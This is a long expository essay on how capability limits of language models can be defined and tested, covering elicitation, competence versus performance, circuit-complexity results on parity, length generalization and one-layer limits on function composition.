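# Capability limits of language models: whether they can be identified and how far they can be measured

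## What a capability limit is and what would show one

A language model is a computer program that continues text, one fragment at a time. The same program can answer questions, translate letters, write software and solve equations. People who build, study or regulate these programs make claims about what they can and cannot do. A claim that a model cannot do something asserts a capability limit. A developer may release a model because its staff believe that it cannot help anyone design a pathogen, and a critic may argue that a line of research is futile because models of this design will never reason. Such claims are harder to support than they look, because people observe only that the model did not do the thing when somebody tried to get it to.

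### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Nearly all current models are transformers, neural networks that pass the input through a stack of layers. Each layer revises what the network has computed for every token by drawing on the tokens before it. Training sets the weights, the numbers that determine what each layer computes. One run of the network over its input, called a forward pass, produces a probability for each possible next token. Ordinary software outside the network then picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and starts another forward pass over the longer input.

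The number of layers is the same for every input, so a forward pass takes as many successive steps on a hard question as on an easy one. A model can take more steps by generating a chain of thought, which is text that comes before its answer and becomes part of its input. Each token of this text adds another forward pass.

Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it has. Methods include prompting, fine-tuning, giving the model tools and taking repeated samples. Prompting changes only the input, such as by rewording the question, adding worked examples or asking for step-by-step reasoning. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further on a smaller, more specific set of examples. Researchers disagree about how much fine-tuning one can do before it teaches the model an ability instead of eliciting it.

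What counts as "the model" is also a choice. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, take it to be the bare network, a function from a list of tokens to a list of scores. They call everything around the network, such as the rule for picking tokens, the prompt or a filter on the output, background conditions. They regard this as largely a convention, but it affects what counts as a limit of the model. A perfect filter would stop a commercial chatbot from ever displaying hate speech, but the network inside could still produce it, so the product would have a limit that the network lacks.

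### "Can" and "cannot"

With these terms in place, the definition is short. Model M can do task T at reliability p within budget B if some permitted elicitation e makes M succeed on T with probability at least p. The budget is the resources that a test allows (tokens, samples, tools, fine-tuning data, money), and it settles which elicitations count as permitted. Writing E(B) for the set of those elicitations:

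- M can do T: there is an e in E(B) such that P(M succeeds on T under e) ≥ p.
- M has a capability limit at T: for every e in E(B), P(M succeeds on T under e) < p.

The probability of success is an average over both the random choice of tokens and the items in the task. A stricter definition requires probability p on every item. Under that definition, a model that fails on one rare input has a limit, even though it has none on average. Mathematical results tend to concern the stricter definition, while benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) report averages.

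A language model could be asked to multiply 4,827 by 6,395 under three different conditions. If it can output only the answer, it has to give the leading digits first, although carries from the lower digits can change them, and it cannot write down intermediate results. If it can write out its work, it can split the task into four smaller products (24,135, 434,430, 1,448,100 and 28,962,000) and their sum, 30,868,665, all of which take only single-digit steps. If it has a calculator, it needs only to copy two numbers into the tool and one number out. "The model cannot multiply four-digit numbers" might be true under the first condition and false under the other two, so the claim has no definite meaning unless the condition is specified. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) draws the same comparison with a student who fails a problem in her head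 but solves it immediately with pen and paper.

Under this definition, one successful elicitation proves that a model has a capability, even if all other elicitations fail. Proving that the model lacks it would require ruling out every elicitation the budget permits, but a failure rules out only the one that was tried.

Even repeated failure under one prompt shows only that the success rate is probably low. If 100 independent attempts all fail, the true rate could still be roughly 3%, since a 3% rate would produce such a run about one time in twenty. At that rate, someone who can make 200 attempts and recognise a correct answer would almost certainly get one. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) therefore uses two thresholds on the success probability, a vanishingly small one for statistical impossibility and a higher one for reliable solution, and treats tasks between them as erratic.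 A test can check whether a model meets the higher threshold, but no finite number of failures can establish that its success rate is below the lower one.

A single correct answer can also be weak evidence of a capability. Blind guessing gets half of yes-or-no questions right, so one correct reply shows almost nothing. Guessing almost never gets an eight-digit product right, so one correct product is much better evidence, unless that product appeared in the model's training data.

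### When a success does not count

Harding and Sharadin start from that last proviso. The definition above is close to what they call the orthodox analysis, on which a model has an ability if it reliably succeeds under some set of background conditions. They suggest that practitioners mostly work with this idea, and they think it is too broad. If a model is instructed to output 57 whatever the question, and is then asked for 23 + 34, it gives the right answer without doing any addition. They also give real cases. BERT, an early language model, scored well on tests of whether a set of premises entails a conclusion, largely by using shortcuts such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. GPT-4 had memorised most of a dataset that researchers used to test causal reasoning.

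Their solution draws on a long tradition in the philosophy of human abilities, which holds that people can do something if they would succeed if they tried. Trying is an awkward notion for a neural network, so they replace it with a condition on how the model's output is best explained. A model has the ability if, under some background conditions, its output is reliably correct whenever it is best explained as directed at the task. They propose a behavioural test for whether an output is directed at the task. The output should change when the prompt changes in a way that matters to the task, such as from 23 to 24, and stay the same when the change doesn't matter, such as from "what is" to "what is the sum of". An evaluator runs many items under several sets of background conditions, discards the outputs that fail this test, and looks for reliable success among the rest.

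This means that many apparent failures are not evidence of a capability limit. A refusal, for example, does not show that a model is unable to do a task. On this account, when developers train a model on human ratings to decline harmful requests, they reduce how often it tries but leave its abilities mostly intact. The account also distinguishes worked examples in a prompt, which largely get the model to attempt the right task, from a chain of thought, which makes its attempts more likely to succeed.

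Harding and Sharadin acknowledge one difficulty with their analysis. If training worked so well that no prompt could get a model to attempt hate speech, the conditional "if it tried, it would succeed" might still be true, yet most people would say the model had lost the ability. They hold in reserve an amendment requiring that some action practically available to the model would lead to success. The amendment does not address a second difficulty. Under their protocol, the evaluator examines several sets of background conditions and declares the model unable if no set yields reliable success. That verdict also depends on sets the evaluator has not examined. The conditional analysis defines success better, but the asymmetry between showing an ability and ruling one out remains. It may even increase, because anyone who wants to defend a model can now reclassify a failure as a non-attempt. Harding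 and Sharadin partly prevent this by insisting that evaluators register the test for attempts in advance.

### When a failure does not count

Psychologists have long had to deal with misleading failures. Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what a system knows, from performance, what it does when prompted to show that knowledge. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applied the distinction to machines. Babies know that unsupported objects fall, since infants watching a puppet show stared longer at objects that floated than at objects that rested on a surface. They still drop their toys because they lack the motor control to act on that knowledge. The distinction can also help confirm a difference in competence. A chimpanzee raised among people does not learn to speak, perhaps because it has the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky,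 sign language instead. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the syntax, which is much better evidence of a limit in chimpanzees' competence than their failure to speak.

Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers use the distinction between competence and performance almost exclusively to discount language models' successes. They describe three ways a model can fail at something it is competent to do.

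A model may fail a test of a capability it has because the test demands an extra skill. For example, a model may answer badly when asked which of two sentences is better English, yet assign a higher probability to "every child has studied" than to "every child have studied", which is a more direct measure of its grammar. The test may also allow too little computation, as when it forbids a chain of thought. Finally, other processes inside the network may interfere. Researchers found that a small transformer trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) could already contain a general method for the task while memorised answers still worsened its results on new problems.

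A model can also fail an item for more mundane reasons. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists unstable generation, ambiguous wording and errors in the software that extracts the answer, and concludes that a single failed item is not enough to diagnose the cause. Experiments can sometimes locate the fault. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), which studies models that take images as well as text, measures success at a task as it stands, with correct prerequisite results supplied, and with false ones supplied. For the multiplication above, one would give the model the four correct partial products. If it can add them, the fault was in an earlier step.

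Firestone offered a test case for how far such care can support a negative claim. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, nine convolutional networks, which process images by scanning them for local patterns, stayed at or near chance when judging whether two simple shapes were the same or different. On one problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was no better than chance after a million. Firestone considered other explanations for the gap. Eyesight did not explain it, humans and machines chose between the same two labels, and nobody had tailored the images to people, since ducklings manage similar tasks. He concluded that the difference was probably deep, though he allowed that some other test might overturn that conclusion.

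The verdict has not held up well. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, found that visual reasoning tasks might not require feedback connections, contrary to earlier suggestions. As late as 2022, further experiments seemed to show that convolutional networks could learn the same-different relation only for shapes like those in their training data. Then Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, reported near-perfect accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of images from certain pretrained transformers. Transformers are a different architecture, so this result does not refute a claim about convolutional networks. *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025) tests that claim directly. Its networks learned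 the relation through meta-learning, which means training on many small learning problems so that the network gets better at picking up new ones. Firestone had ruled out the superficial explanations that concern the test, but he had not varied the training, and could hardly have done so exhaustively.

### Four places where a limit can lie

The episode is easier to describe with four possible sources of failure kept apart.

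A model's expressivity is the set of functions it could compute under some setting of its weights. If no setting computes a function, no training or prompting will make the model compute it. There are only 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, so a big enough network could store all their products. An expressivity limit on multiplication therefore has to apply either to networks of a stated size or to numbers of unbounded length.

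Learnability concerns which functions a model will learn from a feasible amount of training data, out of all those it can express. For example, there may be weights that would let a model multiply exactly, but the usual training procedure may never find them. The same-different relation (whether two items are the same) looked like a limit of this sort for some years, but the limit turned out to apply only to particular training methods.

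A limit may also be specific to one trained model. For example, GPT-2 might fail at a sum that its successor, a larger model of similar design trained on more data, gets right. Lastly, the limit may lie in the test, which may allow too few tokens, use a confusing prompt or have a faulty answer key.

The first three kinds of limit are nested. If no weights can compute something, no training can find weights that do, and if no training can find them, no trained model has the capability. The reverse implications don't hold, and a limit of the test implies none of the other three. Yet the evidence is nearly always one trained model's score on one test, while the interesting claims are about what training can find or what any weights can compute.

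### Guerzhoy's taxonomy of skeptical arguments

Skeptics have argued for limits on language models in very different vocabularies. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorts the arguments by what each would have to mean in the theory of computation, the branch of mathematics that studies what computers can do and at what cost. He takes "human-level language generation" as the common target and distinguishes five types of claim:

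- It is uncomputable: no computer of any kind could do it. He files Ada Lovelace's remark of 1843 here, that the Analytical Engine can do only what we know how to order it to perform.
- It is intractable: a computer could do it in principle, but not in any feasible time. Jerry Fodor's argument from the frame problem, roughly the problem of working out what an action leaves unchanged, belongs here in a hedged form.
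- It is unlearnable: a feasible program exists, but language models cannot learn it from a feasible amount of data. Yann LeCun's argument that language models lack a model of the world comes out as a claim of this type.
- It is not representable: the models lack the capacity to express it. Guerzhoy reads the phrase "stochastic parrots" this way, as likening language models to n-gram models, which predict each word from a fixed number of preceding words and provably cannot add arbitrary integers.
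- It is a category error to expect it, because human language is not a computational process at all.

Of the four sources above, "not representable" is a limit of expressivity and "unlearnable" is a limit of learnability. The first two types are stronger than either because they would apply to every computer. No test of outputs could show the fifth. Skeptics usually take their examples from a single trained model or a single test, but none of the five types concerns either.

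Guerzhoy's main finding is that a surprisingly large number of the arguments reduce to claims about learnability, including several that sound like claims about what is possible in principle. This is partly because when a skeptic says that models lack some mechanism, he treats it by default as a claim about learning, since large neural networks can represent a very wide range of mechanisms. That reading is reasonable, though a skeptic might object that she meant something stronger. If Guerzhoy is right, most of the debate is about what a given training procedure will find in a given body of data, which is the question hardest to answer with theory.

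One of Guerzhoy's cases shows how a failure in one trained model can be taken for a limit on a whole class of models. In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller looked at GPT-2's failures to complete "Three plus five equals" and judged the problem to be beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM", meaning any model that learns from text alone. Guerzhoy thinks GPT-3's success at arithmetic falsified this prediction, if it was a claim about what such models can learn, and he notes that other researchers have since taught arithmetic to small transformers. He also suspects that an intuition about representation was behind the prediction, since GPT-2's wrong answers looked like digits strung together at random, much as an n-gram model would produce them.

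He cautions that putting an argument in formal terms does not prove it. Some of the arguments cannot be stated formally, and those that can are still far from proven, usually because nobody has a precise enough account of the human ability in question, or because the relevant theorems cover the worst case and reveal little about typical cases. But stating an argument formally does expose the gap between it and a proof. Iris van Rooij and colleagues published a proof meant to show that such systems cannot learn human-level cognition, and because the claim was stated formally, Guerzhoy could point out that the proof establishes something else.

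Guerzhoy also questions an assumption behind many arguments of the second and third types, the unproven conjecture P ≠ NP. Roughly, this is the conjecture that some problems have solutions that can be checked quickly but not found quickly. He argues that if producing creatures with human language is intractable given that conjecture, then either the conjecture is false or humans emerged by an exponentially unlikely accident. This is an objection to the view that no physical process could feasibly produce such creatures. It does not rule out the more modest view that evolution involved more trial and error than any laboratory could carry out.

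### Whether a proof can do better than a test

The people who tested GPT-3 in 2020 mostly tried to get it to make mistakes. Adam Sobieszek and Tadeusz Price objected that no number of such attempts could reveal a limit.

A test result doesn't show whether a failure comes from a necessary limitation, the wording of the question or the state of one particular model. The alternative is to reason from how language models work. A model that learns to predict text can give right answers only if those answers follow a pattern in its training text and a prompt can identify the task. For example, we can know without a test that a model whose training ended in 2020 cannot report the results of the 2022 Winter Olympics.

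The criticism of testing seems right, but the proposed remedy is less secure. The Olympics example holds only for a budget that forbids new information, because a search tool or a news report pasted into the prompt removes the obstacle. The same reasoning led to the bolder conclusion that no prompt can reliably direct such a model towards truth. That conclusion depends on premises about which regularities training will pick up, which are themselves claims about learnability that no theorem supports.

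Unlike a test, a mathematical proof can cover every elicitation in a class at once, so it is the only kind of evidence as general as the claim that a model cannot do something. A prompt is an input, so a theorem about all inputs covers all prompts, including those nobody has thought of. If the theorem also holds for every setting of the weights, it covers all fine-tuning that leaves the architecture unchanged.

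However, a theorem concerns a mathematical object, and someone has to show that the object resembles the model in use. The proof may assume that the network calculates with limited precision, or it may rest on an unproven conjecture. It may establish that failure sets in for sufficiently long inputs without specifying how long, in which case we can't tell from it whether the model fails on four-digit numbers. It also applies only to the amount of computation it assumes. Millière and Rathkopf cite theoretical work by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal which found that transformers cannot solve many sequential reasoning problems in a single forward pass, but that each further token they write extends, in theory, what they can compute.

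## Parity: a proved limit on a single forward pass

Parity is the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. The string 10110 contains three, so the answer is yes. A person can solve it by starting with "no", reading from left to right and switching the answer at every 1, and a machine with only two states can do the same. Parity also determines the effect of repeated negation in ordinary logic, since putting "it is not the case that" in front of a statement reverses its truth value if done an odd number of times and preserves it otherwise. The task is easy to state and score, and theorists have used it for years to study what a transformer cannot do in one forward pass.

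### Why averaging is a poor way to count

In a transformer, information passes between positions in the text only through attention. Each layer contains one or more attention heads. For each position, a head scores every position it can draw on, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and returns the weighted average of the vectors at those positions. A feedforward network then transforms the vector at each position separately.

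If an attention head weights n bits equally and k of them are 1s, it returns k/n. Flipping one bit changes this value by 1/n, so among 1,000 bits, 517 ones give 0.517 and 518 give 0.518. A flip rarely changes whether most of the bits are 1s, but it always changes their parity. The head could give a few positions more weight, but the others would then count for even less, and parity depends on every bit.

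Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, derived two results from this weakness. The stronger one concerns hard attention, a simplification in which each head puts all its weight on the position with the highest score. For any such transformer and any long enough string, one can fix 10% of the bits, or any other fixed fraction above zero, so that the output depends on at most c of the remaining bits, where c does not grow with the length of the string. The proof works layer by layer, fixing bits that score so highly that the heads attend to them and to almost nothing else. Some free bit then has no effect on the output, but flipping it changes the parity, so the transformer must get one of the two strings wrong.

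This theorem assumes almost nothing about the network except that the number of layers and heads stays fixed as the string gets longer. The weights can be arbitrarily large, and the positions don't have to hold vectors. The theorem doesn't apply to every question about a long string. A single head can check whether a string consists entirely of 1s by attending to a 0 if there is one, because one 0 is enough to determine the answer, whereas parity depends on every bit.

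Hahn proved a weaker result for soft attention, which actual language models use and which gives every position some weight. Changing one symbol in an input of length n changes the output by at most a constant divided by n. Roughly, if the attention scores stay within a fixed range, no position can get a weight above some constant over n, so changing a symbol shifts the averages computed at other positions by an amount of that order. Later layers can magnify the shift by at most a constant factor, provided the functions applied at each position are Lipschitz-continuous, meaning their output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in their input.

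The soft-attention result limits how confident a network can be when it computes parity correctly. Two strings that differ in one bit have opposite parities, but the network gives them nearly the same probability of being odd. For long strings, it can classify both correctly only if both probabilities are close to one half. Its cross-entropy, the usual measure of loss in training, therefore approaches 1 bit per string, the same as if it assigned each answer a probability of one half. The constant also depends on the network, so the result may not constrain a large model much on short strings.

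### A transformer that does recognise parity

*Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) shows that this loophole exists by writing out the weights of a transformer that recognises parity at any length. The transformer has two layers with two heads each, and it converts the number of 1s into a position in the string.

For 10110 with a marker in front at position 0, a head in the first layer averages over all six positions and obtains k/n and 1/n, here 3/6 and 1/6. At each position i, the feedforward network compares i with k and stores a small positive number only if they are equal, which here happens at position 3. In the second layer, one head gives more weight to odd positions and the other to even ones, and the difference between their averages is positive if the stored number is at an odd position. The difference is positive here because position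 3 is odd, which shows that the number of 1s is odd.

The resulting signal is tiny, with size 2 tanh(c)/n² when n is even, where c is any positive constant. With c = 1 and n = 1,000, the network assigns the right answer a probability of about 0.5000004. It still scored perfectly when Chiang and Cholak ran it on strings of up to 1,000 bits. Hahn's hard-attention theorem doesn't apply to this construction because its heads average. The construction is consistent with his soft-attention result because its confidence falls as the string gets longer.

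A second version violates an assumption of the soft-attention result. Layer normalization, a standard step in transformers, divides the vector at each position by its spread. A difference of one millionth can become as large as a difference of one, so the step is not Lipschitz-continuous. With it, Chiang and Cholak could make the cross-entropy as small as they liked at every length. But every implementation they knew of adds a small constant before dividing, for numerical stability, and with that constant the cross-entropy still grew with length. Their network also needs each position as input, expressed as a fraction of the total length, which is nonstandard but easy to compute. *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (2025) later gave a three-layer construction in which the sign of the output again gives the answer.

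### AC0 and TC0

Theorists usually place such results within circuit complexity, which classifies problems by the circuits that solve them. A circuit is made of gates, each of which computes something simple from its inputs. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output. AC0 is the class of problems that can be solved by circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates with constant depth, which stays the same for longer inputs, and polynomial size, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. Each gate can take any number of inputs. For example, checking whether a string of bits contains a 1 is in AC0, because a single OR gate connected to every bit can compute this.

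In 1984, Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Michael Sipser proved that parity is not in AC0, which means that no constant-depth circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates can compute it unless the number of gates grows faster than any polynomial in the number of bits. For four bits, a shallow circuit can use one AND gate for each of the eight odd patterns and an OR gate to combine them, but the number of odd patterns doubles with each extra bit and exceeds 500 trillion at 50 bits.

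TC0 also allows majority gates, which output 1 if more than half their inputs are 1. Fixing some inputs at 0 or 1 turns a majority gate into a test for whether at least j of the remaining inputs are 1. A circuit can compute parity by combining these tests. With four bits, the number of 1s is odd if it is at least 1 but not at least 2, or at least 3 but not at least 4. Longer strings need more gates but no more depth, so parity is in TC0.

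*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys where transformers fit among circuit classes. The usual argument replaces each part of each layer with a small circuit and connects the circuits. Because the number of layers is fixed, so is the depth of the combined circuit. AND, OR and NOT gates suffice for a common form of hard attention. Soft attention also needs majority gates, because it has to average n numbers. Without a chain of thought, a soft-attention transformer can therefore compute only what is in TC0. This bound assumes that the number of bits of precision in the arithmetic grows with the logarithm of the input length. If the precision is constant, the bound tightens to AC0, and parity is again impossible for long enough strings.

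Logarithmic precision is probably the better idealisation at the lengths people use, even though real hardware uses a fixed number of bits. The tighter bound for fixed precision describes what happens as strings grow without limit, and about 20 bits are enough to number a million positions.

TC0 is an upper bound, so a transformer cannot solve problems outside it and may not be able to solve every problem inside it. Parity is in TC0, which means only that this argument does not rule it out. Chiang and Cholak's network is the evidence that a transformer can express parity.

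### Why training might miss a solution that exists

Chiang and Cholak also tried to train transformers on parity instead of setting the weights by hand, but they failed, as earlier researchers had. If weights that solve the problem exist, the difficulty must be in finding them.

In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin (2024) proposed an explanation based on average sensitivity, which is the average number of bits in a random string that would each change the answer if flipped alone. For parity on n bits, this is n, the maximum. For majority, it grows only with the square root of n and is about 8 for 100 bits, because a single bit matters only when the number of ones is close to half of n.

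They proved that a transformer can compute a highly sensitive function of long inputs only at a very sharp minimum of the loss, where a slight change to the weights makes the loss much worse. Training adjusts the weights in small steps that reduce the loss, and it may not reach such a narrow region. The hand-built network suggests why the minimum is so sharp, since its answer depends on a signal of order 1/n², which a small error elsewhere could swamp.

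The theorem does not prove that training must fail. Hahn and Rofin point out that it describes the shape of the loss, not the path that training takes across it. It also concerns the limit of very long inputs, covers only functions with a single output, and applies to encoders, which are transformers where each position can draw on both earlier and later positions. Language models are decoders, where each position can draw only on earlier ones.

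### Longer strings than any in training

A network that has learned parity for 20 bits may have learned a general rule or only a method that works for 20 bits. To find out which, researchers test length generalization, or success on inputs longer than any seen in training. Transformers can fail this test even on trivial tasks. Chiang and Cholak trained them to report whether the first bit of a string is 1, and found that they could have trouble with longer strings. If an attention head gives the first position a score of 5 and all others 0, that position gets 94% of the weight among 10 positions but only 13% among 1,000. Multiplying the scores by the logarithm of the length fixed the problem and also improved machine translation.

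Earlier work had shown that, for certain tasks and under an idealised form of training, transformers generalize to every length once the training strings are long enough, but it did not establish how long they must be. Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, gave the first bounds on that length, for networks of one and two layers. Given two networks and a long string, they construct a short string on which each network gives nearly the same output as on the long one. Two networks that agree on all short strings must therefore nearly agree on long ones, so a learner that matches the true function on short strings will nearly match it on long ones. In one of their settings, the sufficient length grows exponentially with the number of bits of precision.

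*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) then proved that no such figure is computable in general. The paper uses C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs count how many positions so far meet some condition. C-RASP programs recognise the same sets of strings as transformers that use fixed precision everywhere except inside attention. For two or more layers, no algorithm can take a limit on program size and return a training length that guarantees success on all longer strings.

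The proof uses strings to represent possible solutions to equations, with the number of times each letter occurs giving the value of one variable. A program can count the letters to check whether these values satisfy equations such as x·y = z, so it accepts some string exactly when the equations have a solution in whole numbers. If a computable length bound existed, one could find out whether a solution exists by checking every string up to that length, but mathematicians have known for decades that no algorithm can decide this in general.

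If the network also rounds inside attention, a bound exists, but it is exponential in the precision. A network with p bits of precision can accept only the strings that contain at least 2^p copies of the letter a, so it differs from a network that rejects everything only on strings at least that long. With 16 bits, that is 65,536 letters.

These results do not contradict those of Izzo and colleagues, who require the functions applied at each position to be Lipschitz-continuous. Layer normalization broke that assumption in the parity construction, and Yang and colleagues suspect that C-RASP programs must break it too. Their theorem also describes the worst case over all programs of a given size, so particular tasks may be far easier. They offer it as one reason why trained transformers generalize from, say, 50 symbols to 150 and then deteriorate. That seems possible, but such networks also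 deteriorate for other reasons, including the choice of starting weights and learning rate. A safer conclusion is that a model's perfect test record up to some length does not by itself guarantee success beyond it.

### Seven theories against the same tasks

The theories so far disagree about parity, and they also make predictions about many other tasks. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compares seven of them. It works out which of 19 tasks should be easy or hard for a transformer in a single forward pass under each theory, proving new results where the literature had gaps. The tasks include parity, majority, looking up the symbol at a given index, binary addition, matching brackets and finding paths in graphs. Some involve a "hop", which means finding the last earlier occurrence of the current symbol and moving to the symbol after it.

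They then measured success in three ways:

- **Learning.** They trained a four-layer transformer from scratch on inputs of a single size, from 8 to 256, with between 256 and 65,536 examples, and tested it on new inputs of that size.
- **Length generalization.** They trained on sizes 8 to 32 and tested up to 256, using three model sizes and nine ways of encoding position.
- **Pretrained models.** They gave five commercial or open models (GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) a description of the task and three solved examples, with reasoning switched off, at sizes up to 128.

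A task counted as easy if performance at the largest size reached 90% on a scale from 0% for the best constant guess to 100% for a perfect score. For parity, this means 95% of answers correct. The grading was generous, since one successful run or model was enough. The last three columns of the table below give the number of correct predictions.

| Theory | How it models a transformer | Parity | Learning (19 tasks) | Length (16 tasks) | Pretrained (17 tasks) |
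|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | Hard attention to earlier positions; can track order but not count in cycles | Hard | 15 | 10 | 11 |
| AC0 | Constant-depth circuits without majority gates | Hard | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| TC0 | Constant-depth circuits with majority gates | Easy | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| C-RASP | Programs that count earlier positions | Hard | 16 | 13 | 12 |
| MPC | Many small computers exchanging messages in a fixed number of rounds | Easy | 10 | 8 | 4 |
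| BAPO | A fixed amount of information passing from earlier text to later text | Easy | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| Sensitivity | Hard if average sensitivity grows in proportion to length | Hard | 6 | 5 | 2 |

Sensitivity applies only to functions of bits, so it made just 9, 6 and 7 predictions in the three experiments.

No theory fits all the results, and most of the errors come from what each theory leaves out. Star-free, AC0 and BAPO assume hard attention, which cannot take an average, so they class majority as hard, but small transformers learned it and generalized to longer strings. C-RASP can average but cannot select where to attend based on content, so it classes even a single hop as hard. Small transformers learned that too, and 5 of the 27 combinations of model size and position encoding generalized to size 256. TC0 and MPC class 17 of the 19 tasks as easy, but the small transformers learned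 only 8.

Altabaa and colleagues conclude that predictions of "hard" are much more reliable than predictions of "easy". In a tally of their grid for the learning experiment, 34 of 40 "hard" predictions were correct, compared with 47 of 83 "easy" ones. They attribute the gap partly to the fact that an "easy" prediction often rests on a network someone built by hand, which training may not find, or on an upper bound, which means only that nobody has ruled the task out. The mix of outcomes also explains some of the gap. The pretrained models solved only 2 of their 17 tasks, so a rule that called every task hard would have scored 15, more than any of the seven theories. In the learning experiment the same rule would have scored 11, and C-RASP and star-free did clearly better.

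The pretrained models did not behave like larger versions of the small networks. At the largest size they solved only two tasks: checking whether all the bits are 1s and checking whether a graph contains a given edge. They failed at majority and at looking up a symbol by its index as the inputs grew, but a four-layer network trained on those tasks managed both, so neither failure can be a limit of the architecture. The small networks, however, failed to learn the edge task when the training data labelled only the final answer. When Altabaa and colleagues put the query first and labelled every edge as matching it or not, the networks learned the task at every size but one. Without this change in training, the earlier failure would have looked like a limit on small transformers.

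### What the failure on parity is evidence of

The small transformers failed to learn parity at the shortest length tested, 8 bits. After training on 65,536 strings, they correctly classified between 49.7% and 59.1% of a sample of their own training examples, depending on the run. Only 256 different 8-bit strings exist, so each appeared about 256 times in the training set, and a lookup table with 256 entries would have been enough to classify them all.

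Four of the seven theories predict that parity is hard, but three of those predictions come from a limit on what a transformer can express as strings grow longer. Such a limit cannot explain failure on 8 bits, because an AC0-style circuit can compute parity at that length with 128 AND gates and one OR gate. If expressivity were the obstacle, training should work on short strings and fail on longer ones. Altabaa and colleagues conclude that star-free, AC0 and C-RASP predict the difficulty correctly but for the wrong reason, and that the main barrier is optimization.

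They suspect that sensitivity is closest to the actual mechanism. It is at least the right kind of explanation, since it concerns what training finds. But Hahn and Rofin's theorem covers encoders in the limit of long inputs, and these networks were decoders reading 8 bits, so it does not imply this result either. The sensitivity explanation also wrongly predicts that binary addition would be easy. A simpler possibility is that 2,048 training steps at one learning rate were too few. The same networks did learn the parity of two or three hidden bits within a longer string, though at most one run in 25 succeeded for strings of 64 bits or more.

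A correct prediction of failure therefore helps with forecasting but does little to explain the failure. Anyone who trains a similar network in a similar way should expect it to fail on parity, whichever theory they hold. But the theories imply different remedies. Overcoming a limit of expressivity requires changing the architecture or the budget, while a different training signal might be enough to overcome a limit of learnability, as it was for finding edges. The score alone is not enough to distinguish these cases, and doing so here also required the accuracy on training examples.

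The cause of the pretrained models' failure is less clear, because nobody trained them specifically on parity, and the way they split text into tokens may matter as much as their architecture. Their failure also depended on how much they could reason before answering. With a chain of thought, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks up to size 128, including parity.

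## Function composition: what one pass cannot do and written steps can

Parity depends on every bit of the input, whereas many everyday questions depend on only two facts, one of which the model has to find before it can look up the other. Suppose a prompt contains one list of people's maternal grandmothers ("Ada's grandmother is Ruth") and another of the grandmothers' birthdays ("Ruth was born on 4 May"), and ends with the question "When was Ada's grandmother born?" A person would find Ruth's name next to Ada's in the first list, then look up Ruth in the second.

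Function composition means applying one function to the result of another. If g maps each person to a grandmother and f maps each grandmother to a date, then f(g(Ada)) is the date for Ada's grandmother. Researchers call each lookup a hop, so asking for this date is a two-hop question.

Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, studied function composition because of a published example in which a model gave the wrong birthday for Frédéric Chopin's father, although the prompt named his father and gave the father's date of birth. They suspected that difficulty with composition was one cause of such false statements. Ordinary reading also requires composition, as when "it" refers to "this problem" and "this problem" refers to an earlier sentence.

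A chain of thought splits the question into easy parts. Once the model has written "Ada's grandmother is Ruth, who was born on", only one lookup remains. The question is difficult when the model has to give the date immediately.

### Why one layer fails on long lists

Peng and colleagues proved that a transformer with a single layer cannot answer such questions reliably once the lists are long enough. Their proof uses three imaginary people. Faye has the list of birthdays, Grace has the list of grandmothers, and Xavier has to give the answer. All three know that the question is about Ada. Faye and Grace can each send Xavier a message, but they cannot talk to each other. Grace only needs to send the name of Ada's grandmother, "Ruth". Faye doesn't know whose birthday is needed, so her message has to contain enough information to recover any birthday on her list.

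If Faye's list gives each of n grandmothers one of n possible dates, there are n^n possible lists, and identifying one of them takes n log₂ n bits. If Faye sends fewer bits, at least two lists must produce the same message. Those lists disagree about somebody's birthday, and if that person is Ada's grandmother, Xavier cannot know which date is right.

The rest of the proof shows how little room an attention head leaves for Faye's message. A head returns a weighted average of vectors, which is the sum of the weighted vectors divided by the sum of the weights. Each sum splits into a part from Faye's tokens, a part from Grace's and a part from the question. Xavier can therefore reproduce the head's output if Faye sends him her part of both sums, which takes d numbers for the vectors and one for the weights. With H heads and p bits per number, her whole message takes H(d + 1)p bits. The layer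 must therefore get some questions wrong if

H(d + 1)p < n log n.

In the theorem's statement, d is the embedding dimension, the length of the vector that represents each token, but in the paper's definitions and proof it is the length of a single head's output, which is much smaller. For a layer with 96 heads, outputs of length 128 and 16-bit numbers, H(d + 1)p is 96 × 129 × 16 = 198,144 bits, which n log n exceeds at about 14,350 entries. The embedding dimension in a standard layer of this shape is 96 × 128 = 12,288, and using that for d would raise the threshold to about 950,000 entries.

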